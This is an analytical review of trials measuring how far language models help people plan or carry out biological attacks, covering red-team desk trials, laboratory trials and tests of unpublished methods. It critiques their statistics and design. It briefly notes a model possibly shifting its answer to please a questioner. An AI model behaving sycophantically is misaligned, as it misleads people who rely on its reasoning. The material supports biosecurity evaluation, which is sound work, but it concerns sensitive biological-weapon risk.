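Two trials from early 2024 are still widely cited, although the models in them are long out of date. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the first, a red-team exercise at RAND, a US research institute. Teams planned a hypothetical biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. The original design allowed each team up to seven weeks and each member up to 80 hours. Experts then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility.

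The experts' scores showed no statistically significant difference in viability between the two sets of plans. The *p*-value was 0.64, which means that if the models had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the models available at the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

The trial had only 15 teams, three of which had different backgrounds from the other twelve, so it could have missed a considerable effect. The scores also left little room for an effect to show, because every plan fell between untenable and problematic, according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a summary on an online forum. If a task is so hard that everyone fails, a model can improve plans a good deal without making any of them viable.

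OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants did five written tasks about known threats, usually in about three hours. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 points for students.

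None of these differences was statistically significant, but that depended on how OpenAI corrected for running many tests. A researcher who runs many tests will find some "significant" results by luck, so a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, requires stronger evidence from each test. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups. If it divided the usual 5% threshold among all 50 combinations, the threshold for each was 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

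Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected mainly to this correction. Their objection was reasonable, because the correction guards against false alarms, and OpenAI itself wrote that in a safety test a missed danger could be far worse than a false alarm. But choosing total accuracy after seeing the results would be no better, since researchers can nearly always find one measure that favours the conclusion they want. Researchers should instead name one main measure in advance. On either analysis, GPT-4 probably helped a little, by less than one point out of ten.

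The figures also don't establish that experts gained more than students. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some time dealing with refusals. Neither version could browse the web, which would have limited their help with anything recent. Participants mostly relied on well-known techniques, so the trial provides very little evidence about newer ones.

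### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

By 2025 the models were much better, and people who used them got much better results. In a study published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, a team led by Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices work from eight sets of biology tasks. Several of these sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, have already come up as tests of models alone. Participants with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

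The study combined two designs. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with and without models, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience did the longer tasks. The organisers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without models. They worked for up to 13 hours on the longest task.

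Overall, novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without a model and over 17% with one. Their average rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the companion test about human pathogens.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall result by writing that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. That wording is misleading, because 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. If *p*₀ is the accuracy without a model and *p*₁ the accuracy with one, the odds ratio is

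$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. Accuracy rose by roughly 13 percentage points, to about three and a half times its starting level. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so some increase is well established.

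The distinction matters when a tester compares recent and established methods. Suppose novices without a model correctly answer 5% of questions about recent methods and 50% of those about established ones, and a model multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 in both cases. Accuracy then rises to 18% on recent methods and 81% on established ones.

| Way of measuring uplift | Recent methods | Established methods | Which looks larger |
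|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 4.16 | 4.16 | Neither |
| Ratio of accuracies | 3.6 | 1.6 | Recent |
| Percentage points | 13 | 31 | Established |

All three rows describe the same results, so a tester who picks the measure after seeing them can report whichever answer they like. Percentage points are the best default for judging risk because they show how many more attempts succeed out of a given number.

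Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the team had expert scores. On the virology test, the novices averaged 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the novices had up to an hour and a half for each question, three times the experts' limit, so this comparison measures the effect of the extra time as well as that of the model.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the test of routine molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored only 25%. People can evidently fail to use much of a model's ability, so a trial's uplift figure depends partly on how well its participants use models.

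### When everyone has the key paper

The study's exception is more relevant to the difference between known and new methods than its main result. On Long-Form Virology, a design task, participants without models averaged 58.2% and those with models averaged 53.4%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the scores showed no sign of the large gains found elsewhere.

In this task, the organisers gave every participant the published paper describing the system the task is based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this changed the task from finding literature to reading a paper, and Scale AI's own summary says that it likely reduced how much a model helped. This explanation is plausible, because the models could no longer help by finding the right source, and people with some scientific training could apparently work from the paper without a model.

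The participants' background doesn't explain the result. People from the same group also did a DNA design task for which they received no such paper, and they averaged 77.8% with models and 16.7% without them.

If the explanation is right, uplift depends heavily on how easily people can find a method. A model that can find the key paper should then provide more uplift on recent methods, where a novice may not know such a paper exists.

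But this evidence is indirect. About 15 people did the task, and nobody did it without the paper, so the study can't separate the paper's effect from that of the task's other unusual features. The organisers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help. A direct test would use one recent and one established method, with a random half of the participants in each group given the paper. If models help mainly by finding the method, the paper should reduce the uplift far more for the recent method than for the established one.

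### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic has used desk trials to help decide which safeguards its models need. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources. The others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

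The comparison group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported these as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, so none of the plans would have worked as written.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 stayed under the lower limit, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out needing stricter safeguards and applied them as a precaution. That caution was justified, because one or two unusual people could easily shift the average of a group this small by three points. If the comparison group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have counted as an uplift of 2.86 times, above the lower limit.

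Limits set as ratios are also harder to reach on easy tasks than on hard ones. Because the comparison group averaged 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4 times, so no model could have reached the upper limit. On an established method for which people average 40% with the internet alone, no model could exceed even the lower limit. On a recent method for which they average 5%, a model could reach the upper limit by raising the average to 25%. A developer that uses the same ratio for both kinds of method would be much quicker to warn about recent ones, even where the gain in percentage points is smaller.

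Anthropic ran a harder trial for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for a virus that is hard to work with but well described in published research. Each had 16 hours. The graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the whole procedure.

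| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Six more biologists had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the group with Mythos Preview did significantly better, but it shows the internet-only group's average on a chart without stating the number in the text. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt still had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would count as notable.

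This trial included both an internet group and an older model, and the older model was an unreliable baseline. Mythos Preview's users had 2.3 fewer critical failures than users of Opus 4.6, but only 1.3 fewer than users of Opus 4.5, which is older still. Opus 4.5 may not have been a better assistant than Opus 4.6, because its users could spread their 16 hours over four days and the others had three. But a tester who used only Opus 4.6 as the baseline would have reported nearly twice the uplift of one who used only Opus 4.5.

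The trial also limits what one can conclude from Long-Form Virology. The method was published and the participants were trained to read such papers, but the model still helped them. So models must help with more than finding the right source, at least when the work involves combining many sources over a long protocol.

### Writing a plan and improving one

The largest desk trial so far separates two kinds of help. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model with 527 participants, who each planned a hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject.

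Some participants planned with the model from the start, and others with only a traditional search engine. Some of the search-engine group came back for a second day to improve their plans with the model. Gupta and colleagues call the benefit to people starting from scratch "generative" uplift and the benefit to people with an existing plan "revisionist" uplift. They counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale for both kinds of help.

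Only the radiological plans met this standard, and they no longer did after the model had further safety training. Biology gave the least cause for concern. In at least one field, the model significantly improved results for one kind of help and significantly worsened them for the other, so a trial that tests only one kind can be misleading.

The comparison for revised plans is flawed, however, because nobody came back for a second day without the model. Part of any improvement may therefore come from the four extra hours of work. This would exaggerate the model's help, which makes the lack of material uplift in biology more convincing.

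The two teams measured different things, which may explain why the biology result looks inconsistent with the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues mostly asked separate questions with known answers, while Gupta and colleagues had experts judge whole plans, in which one good answer may make little difference. The teams also used different models. Neither team compared old methods with new ones, and comparing fields can't replace that test because each field has both old and new methods.

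### A downloadable model as the baseline

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with no internet group. Before releasing Beam, a model that anyone can download, Reflection wanted to know whether it would help a novice more than Kimi K3, which was already available to download. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only their assigned model. Reflection chose this virus because scientists had already reconstructed it and described the work, so the trial tested help with a known method.

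The ten people with Beam averaged 0.4 points and the ten with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. Its trial had no internet group, so it couldn't measure uplift over the internet, but the results give the conclusion some support. Scores can't fall below zero, so if nearly everyone with a model scores zero, the model can't have added much for most of them. The main weakness is the small number of participants. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, so the true share among similar people could be as high as 45%. The person who scored 56 also matters more than an outlier usually does, because a developer worried about rare attackers needs to know how well the most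 successful users do.

The result illustrates the difference between knowledge and uplift. Beam scored 61% on the test about human pathogens, about twice the experts' average and the highest of the 13 downloadable models that Reflection compared, yet nine of its ten users made no progress. Refusals may partly explain this, since Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests in a separate test, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. The trial therefore compares the models' tendency to refuse as well as their ability to help.

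Using the latest downloadable model as the baseline also allows risk to build up unnoticed. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by 3 percentage points over the one before, and every developer considers that immaterial. After five releases, the rate has risen by 15 points, and no developer has reported a material increase. A comparison group with the internet and no AI would show the accumulated change, and adding one to a trial of Reflection's size would take only ten more people.

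## How to test hands-on work: laboratory trials

In a laboratory trial, participants do the work as well as describe it. The organisers provide a bench, equipment and a harmless goal, then check whether the cells survived or the DNA is correct. These trials take months to prepare and run, and few people have attempted one.

Laboratory trials can produce sharply different results from desk trials. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a test in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with models completed a set of tasks from similar work slightly less often than novices without them.

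### Why a good plan can fail at the bench

Part of the difference arises because a grader may give 90% to a plan with nine correct steps out of ten, but the one wrong step can ruin the experiment in the laboratory. Even with a perfect plan, someone who carries out each of ten steps correctly 90% of the time will complete all ten in a single attempt only about 35% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute counted a protocol as infeasible if it lacked any essential component, and it checked selected protocols in a real laboratory. This makes its scores more believable, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote the protocols could have followed them.

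The rest of the difference may come from *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that people learn only by practice, such as keeping a sample sterile or recognising unhealthy cells at a glance. Many writers use the term more loosely. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes muscle memory from expert judgment that could be written down but usually isn't, and from know-how spread across a team. A model can't pass on muscle memory in text, but it may well supply the unwritten judgment, as scores on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest.

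### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest trial, which Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added in August. None had its safety classifiers switched on.

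Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five stand-in tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Active Site told them what to produce but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure, which Active Site had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over, so the assessors couldn't tell who had used a model.

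Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial found no significant uplift on this measure (*p* = 0.759).

| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
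| Joining DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| **All three core tasks** | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

Every interval includes zero, though the one for growing cells barely does. Among the 128 people who stayed in the trial, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. People with models also finished the task about six days sooner. This is decent evidence of a real benefit, but it is weaker than it looks because Active Site tested five tasks on two versions of the participant list.

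Active Site divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, the group with models had more people who got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who gets far into a task has passed all its earlier steps. A few persistent people can therefore put their group ahead on many steps. Luck matters just as much for the main result, because so few people finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change that result.

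### What the trial rules out

Because so few people finished, Active Site later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. Active Site estimated from it that people with language models succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often as people without them. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so if the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range.

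A threefold improvement on the average task is therefore unlikely, but a doubling is still possible, and so is a drop of a quarter. Active Site estimated a chance of about 86% that language models help at all, so the finding of "no significant uplift" doesn't show that they have no effect.

For the three core tasks, the interval excludes any gain above 6.9 percentage points. Active Site had planned the trial around a gain of about 22 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records, before the results came out. The respondents' median forecasts also implied a larger gain, from 12% without models to 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

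But a gain of 6.9 points would have doubled the number of people who finished, because the starting rate was so low. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence against the large effect that many experts feared, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The result also applies to a narrow situation. Participants had a working laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials. They did the tasks separately, so nobody had to use the product of one in the next. Active Site drew every task from published techniques, so the trial provides no evidence about help with unpublished methods. It also provides no evidence about help for trained biologists. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that, according to Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience,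 trained biologists may be better placed to benefit.

Some participants may have used the models badly. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, pointed out in a February 2026 post for the AI evaluation group METR that 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, even though pictures might have helped them diagnose failed experiments. However, people who uploaded more pictures or used the models more weren't significantly more successful at growing cells. Better habits might therefore have made less difference than Righetti's explanation suggests, unless success depends on the quality of people's questions rather than the quantity.

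The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti argues that staff are harder to find than money, and suggests running such trials about twice a year alongside quicker tests of each new model. Once the organisers have recruited participants, letting them use another model adds little to the cost. Adding a new comparison group would cost more because each group needs many people, as the results above show.

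### Where the cloning task went wrong

Fewer than one in five people finished the cloning task, and at first the cause seems to be a lack of manual skill. Active Site counted 60 people with models who requested materials. Of these, 56 requested the right ones but only 12 succeeded, which would mean that 44 failed after getting what they needed.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that changes this picture. The analysts read the participants' notebooks and found that many people had requested several sets of materials, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. So they recounted the results based on what each person used in their last attempt.

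| Stage of the cloning task | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Had models | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested any materials, 31 used the wrong materials or method, and 17 chose the right materials and method but still failed. Among those who chose correctly, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

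Choosing the materials and the method needed no manual skill, so it should have been easy for a model to help with, but the transcripts contained a lot of wrong advice. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The low success rate was therefore partly due to the models' advice, and not only to the users' lack of manual skill.

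It isn't clear how large that part is. People who chose correctly were probably more careful than the others, so 41% may be too high for everyone else. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the group with models, compared with 18% of the internet group. That is an optimistic estimate of what good advice could have achieved. The counts also cover only the group with models, so we can't tell whether people chose worse with a model than they would have alone.

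The mistakes about methods matter for comparing old techniques with new ones. Several published techniques can join pieces of DNA, and a person has to pick one that suits the materials. Four people had the right materials but used an unsuitable technique. A model may explain each technique perfectly and still recommend the wrong one, and questions about one method at a time would miss this. Models may also favour whichever technique appears most in their training data, which would usually be an older one. A tester could check for this by recording which technique a model recommends in cases where the newer one is the better choice and in cases where the older one is.

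Rodriguez and colleagues compared the models from the trial with models from 2026 and found that the newer ones no longer made several of the serious mistakes and handled badly written questions much better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, since wrong advice was stopping more people than poor manual skill was. But better advice on cloning would have had a limited effect in 2025, because only 14 of the 77 people with models produced the harmless virus, a separate task for which Active Site supplied the DNA. Completion of all three core tasks couldn't have risen above 18% unless people had used the time they saved on cloning to do better on the virus.

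Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The reanalysis is a good reason to expect higher rates.

### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. None had worked in a biology laboratory. They had about three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, and a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet.

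On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the total with the model rose to four. The paper reports a total of three without the model, but the successes it describes add up to only two.

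Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. This was sensible in a pilot, because it let participants reach the later stages and showed the researchers where problems arose. But the help makes the success rates a poor guide to what novices can do alone, and it probably reduced the difference between the groups.

The pilot's most useful finding was a kind of mistake that a written test would miss. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and speech, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Switching to o1 with its research mode seemed to solve this, though volunteers then complained that the long answers slowed them down. Published methods rarely describe the user's particular machine, so a model that knows a method well may still give bad advice about the equipment.

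Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that hardly anyone can finish without a model, because otherwise there is little room to measure uplift. This advice seems to have a limit. In Active Site's trial, hardly anyone finished the core tasks with or without a model, so the trial lost most of its power to detect a difference. It is better to use tasks that a pilot has shown to be hard without a model but possible with one.

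They also recommend dividing the work into parts that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one. This would have helped at Active Site, where most people had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. Less convincingly, they argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power at all, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. Random assignment deals with differences between people if there are enough participants, and Active Site recruited 153. But they were right that detailed records are valuable, since without notebooks and transcripts nobody could have discovered how many people had used the wrong materials.

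### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Researchers disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND publication *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this protection. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. They use such cases to identify the elements of a successful technical project, and argue that a model can put those elements into words. Three models from 2024 gave them what they judged to be accurate guidance on recovering a known virus, and they concluded that models could already guide motivated people in developing biological weapons.

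That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Accurate guidance doesn't guarantee a successful experiment, and Active Site's participants mostly failed at easier work even with newer models. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical skills without a teacher, but not how often people try and fail. It also involved chemistry, which doesn't require keeping anything alive.

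Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue more carefully that people use "tacit knowledge" to cover very different skills, which they rank by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Following a whole workflow in the right order and recognising common failures each take weeks to months. Adapting a protocol to local conditions can take years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has described takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which thousands of students and amateurs acquire. But most of those students had teachers, so their success is weaker evidence that someone working alone could learn the same skills.

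In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery. Instructions have been available for decades, she writes, but people become competent by failing repeatedly under a mentor, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to use a pipette properly. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that getting a virus from genetic material takes more than putting the material into cells and hoping. According to the same article, working out why a delicate experiment failed is a skill no textbook can fully teach.

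Active Site's data fit SecureBio's view of the basic skills. Most people learned to pipette accurately without a teacher, and those who succeeded typically needed eight attempts without a model and five with one. More than half of the internet group also kept human cells alive and growing through the required stages. But Olvera's view fits the harder tasks better. Seventeen people failed at cloning after choosing the right materials and method, and more than 80% of each group never produced the virus. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that seeing a technique done helps more than reading about it.

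Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that a person who needs a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. The cloning results support her, because many people went ahead with the wrong materials. This barrier would disappear if models stopped making such mistakes, but a lack of manual skill would remain.

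The UK AI Security Institute also has evidence, but has published little of it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the Institute's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model. This doesn't establish uplift without results for a comparison group, since some of Active Site's participants succeeded with only the internet.

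A trial could test whether participants fail because of a model's bad advice or their own lack of skill by adding a third group that gets written answers to its questions from a human expert. If this group did much better than the group with a model, the model's advice would be the main problem. If it did no better, written advice would probably not be enough, and even a much more accurate model might not help. Neither side in the dispute appears to have run this test.

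### Older crafts and newer kits

If manual skill is a serious barrier, it might hinder novices more with some methods than with others. Many older techniques depend on touch, timing and visual judgment, while many newer ones come as kits that leave less to learn by hand. If so, a model would help more with a kit-based method, where the remaining difficulty is choosing the right kit and using it for the right purpose.

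No published trial appears to have tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from comparing two of Active Site's tasks, growing human cells and cloning. Growing human cells is an old craft that relies on sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. The cloning task involved more decisions on a computer and some work with kits. People did far better at growing cells than at cloning.

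*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes success at growing cells without a model as much higher than anticipated. That is puzzling, because Active Site had assumed a rate of 53% when planning the trial and observed 55%. Cloning, which involves more choices than the craft of growing cells, was much harder than expected, with a success rate of 18% against an assumed 58.5%.

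The models' effect was also in the opposite direction to the one predicted. They raised success at growing cells by 13.6 points and lowered it at cloning by 2.8, a difference of about 16 points in favour of the craft task. The margin of error is roughly 19 points, so the true difference could be zero. The tasks also differed in much more than their reliance on kits. Growing cells required step-by-step instructions, which participants got from the models fairly easily, while cloning required analysing DNA sequences, which the models did poorly. Cloning isn't a recent invention either, so this comparison can't replace one between established and recent methods.

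Still, it shows why a kit doesn't necessarily make a method easy for a novice. The manufacturer can remove much of the manual work, but somebody still has to decide what to put in. Many people got that decision wrong in 2025, and newer models have improved at it. If those improvements carry over to real users, uplift should now grow faster on kit-based methods than on crafts.

A method's age can raise or lower the benefit of using a model. An old craft may have hundreds of demonstration videos, which help people with and without a model. A method published last year may have none, so the model may be the only source of patient, step-by-step help, unless a manufacturer has already made a kit and filmed the instructions. To separate these effects, a trial would need to compare old and new techniques that serve the same harmless purpose, with and without kits, and assign people to each at random.

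## How to test help with methods that have not been published

Nearly all of the trials described so far used tasks that somebody had already solved and written up, so few of them show how much models help with unpublished methods. Asking a model for a danger that nobody knows about could create one, if the model answers well. It is safer to ask about a published danger, but the model may then reproduce an answer from its training data. Answers about untried methods are also hard to grade, because there is no known correct answer to compare them with.

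Testers have found three ways to measure help with unpublished methods. They can question a model about a discovery shortly before its publication, give it harmless data that has never been public, or ask experts to judge whether its plans are new and workable. In the first two designs, testers can check the model's answers against known ones. Experts have no answer key, but they can judge a whole plan, while the first two designs test one piece of reasoning at a time.

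### Testing just before a publication

In December 2024, a group of scientists published a 299-page report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The report warned that releasing such cells could be catastrophic. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes an experiment that Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who co-wrote the report, ran before it was published. Because the report could not have been in any model's training data, he could check the models' answers against it.

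Esvelt recruited twelve people with graduate training in biology who didn't know about the report. He randomly assigned ten to use web search and Claude Sonnet 3.5, then a recent Anthropic model, and two to use web search alone. They had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror version of a common bacterium. Esvelt also questioned Sonnet 3.5 and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, trying not to give hints, and submitted each model's summary after 15 minutes. As a baseline, he graded a 2010 magazine article about a similar organism.

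| Who answered | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Sonnet 3.5 and web search (average) | 28.5 |
| Two biologists with web search only (average) | 43.5 |
| The 2010 article | 36 |
| Sonnet 3.5, questioned by Esvelt | 80.2 |
| Haiku 3.5, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

The biologists with the model scored lower on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The groups, of ten and two people, were so small that a test based on ranks would have given a significant result at the usual 5% level only if the two people without the model had taken the top two places or the bottom two. We therefore can't tell from this trial whether Sonnet 3.5 helped these biologists, misled them or made no difference.

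The conversations are more informative than the averages. Sonnet 3.5 often asserted that mirror bacteria couldn't grow because they would lack usable nutrients, and most of the biologists seem to have accepted this. The report had reached the opposite conclusion. Novices in Active Site's laboratory trial similarly went ahead with the wrong materials, but Esvelt's participants had graduate degrees. General training in a field may not help people much in spotting a model's mistakes about a question that almost nobody in the field has studied.

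The 80 points that Sonnet 3.5 scored when Esvelt questioned it are harder to interpret. He knew the answers, and he acknowledges that he probably helped the model by avoiding irrelevant tangents. He also asked it to give examples and then to reconsider, whether or not it had been right. A model may respond to such pressure by changing its answer to the one the questioner seems to want. Haiku 3.5 kept giving its wrong answer under similar questioning, which is evidence against this explanation, but one conversation with each model isn't enough to settle the matter.

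Two easy controls would help. Someone who doesn't know the answer could put a fixed list of follow-up questions to each model. The tester could also use the same list on a subject known to be harmless. If the model's answers describe a catastrophe there too, its high score on the real question reflects a tendency to agree more than an ability to reason.

The grading also needs a check, because a model may give higher scores to wording like its own. Sonnet 3.5 picked out the relevant phrases from every answer, and five separate copies of a model scored them against the rubric. A human expert could have graded all 15 texts in a day or two.

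### Four stages of disclosure

Esvelt suggests that models pass through four stages. At stage 1, a model can't reason correctly about a new threat, even if the expert questioning it already knows about the threat. At stage 2, it can, but only for such an expert. At stage 3, it can reveal the threat to an expert who doesn't know about it, and at stage 4, to an unskilled user. On mirror bacteria, Haiku 3.5 was at stage 1 and Sonnet 3.5 at stage 2.

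This framework could give developers an early warning. A developer that finds a model at stage 2 learns that the model has most of the necessary reasoning ability before it can reveal the danger to anyone new. But Esvelt warns that a model could skip a stage and could be at different stages for different threats. Two models and one threat are too little evidence to confirm the framework, but it is still a good reason to test every model with both a knowledgeable questioner and a naive one, and to report both results.

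The design's biggest drawback is that each discovery works only once. Newer models such as Mythos 5.1 may well have been trained on text about mirror bacteria, and nobody can now find out whether they would have reached stage 3 without it. Tracking progress over time therefore requires a steady supply of new discoveries. Harmless ones are easy to find, since many laboratories have results that they will publish within the next few months.

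Dangerous unpublished methods are scarcer, but some biologists know of threats they have chosen never to publish. Esvelt proposes inviting these biologists to question new models in a secure setting. He also describes an automated version, in which one model holds many conversations and a second, trained to recognise a particular unpublished threat, reads the transcripts. This would be much easier to repeat. However, the second model must contain information about the threat, so its owner would have to guard it as carefully as the secret itself.

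OpenAI tried something close to the first proposal before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account. Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get sensitive, non-public information about existing and new threats from a version of the model without its usual safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker with no specialist knowledge who is looking for ideas. They concluded that the model was weak at this and "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or new scenarios. OpenAI kept the details secret because publishing them could draw attention to real dangers.

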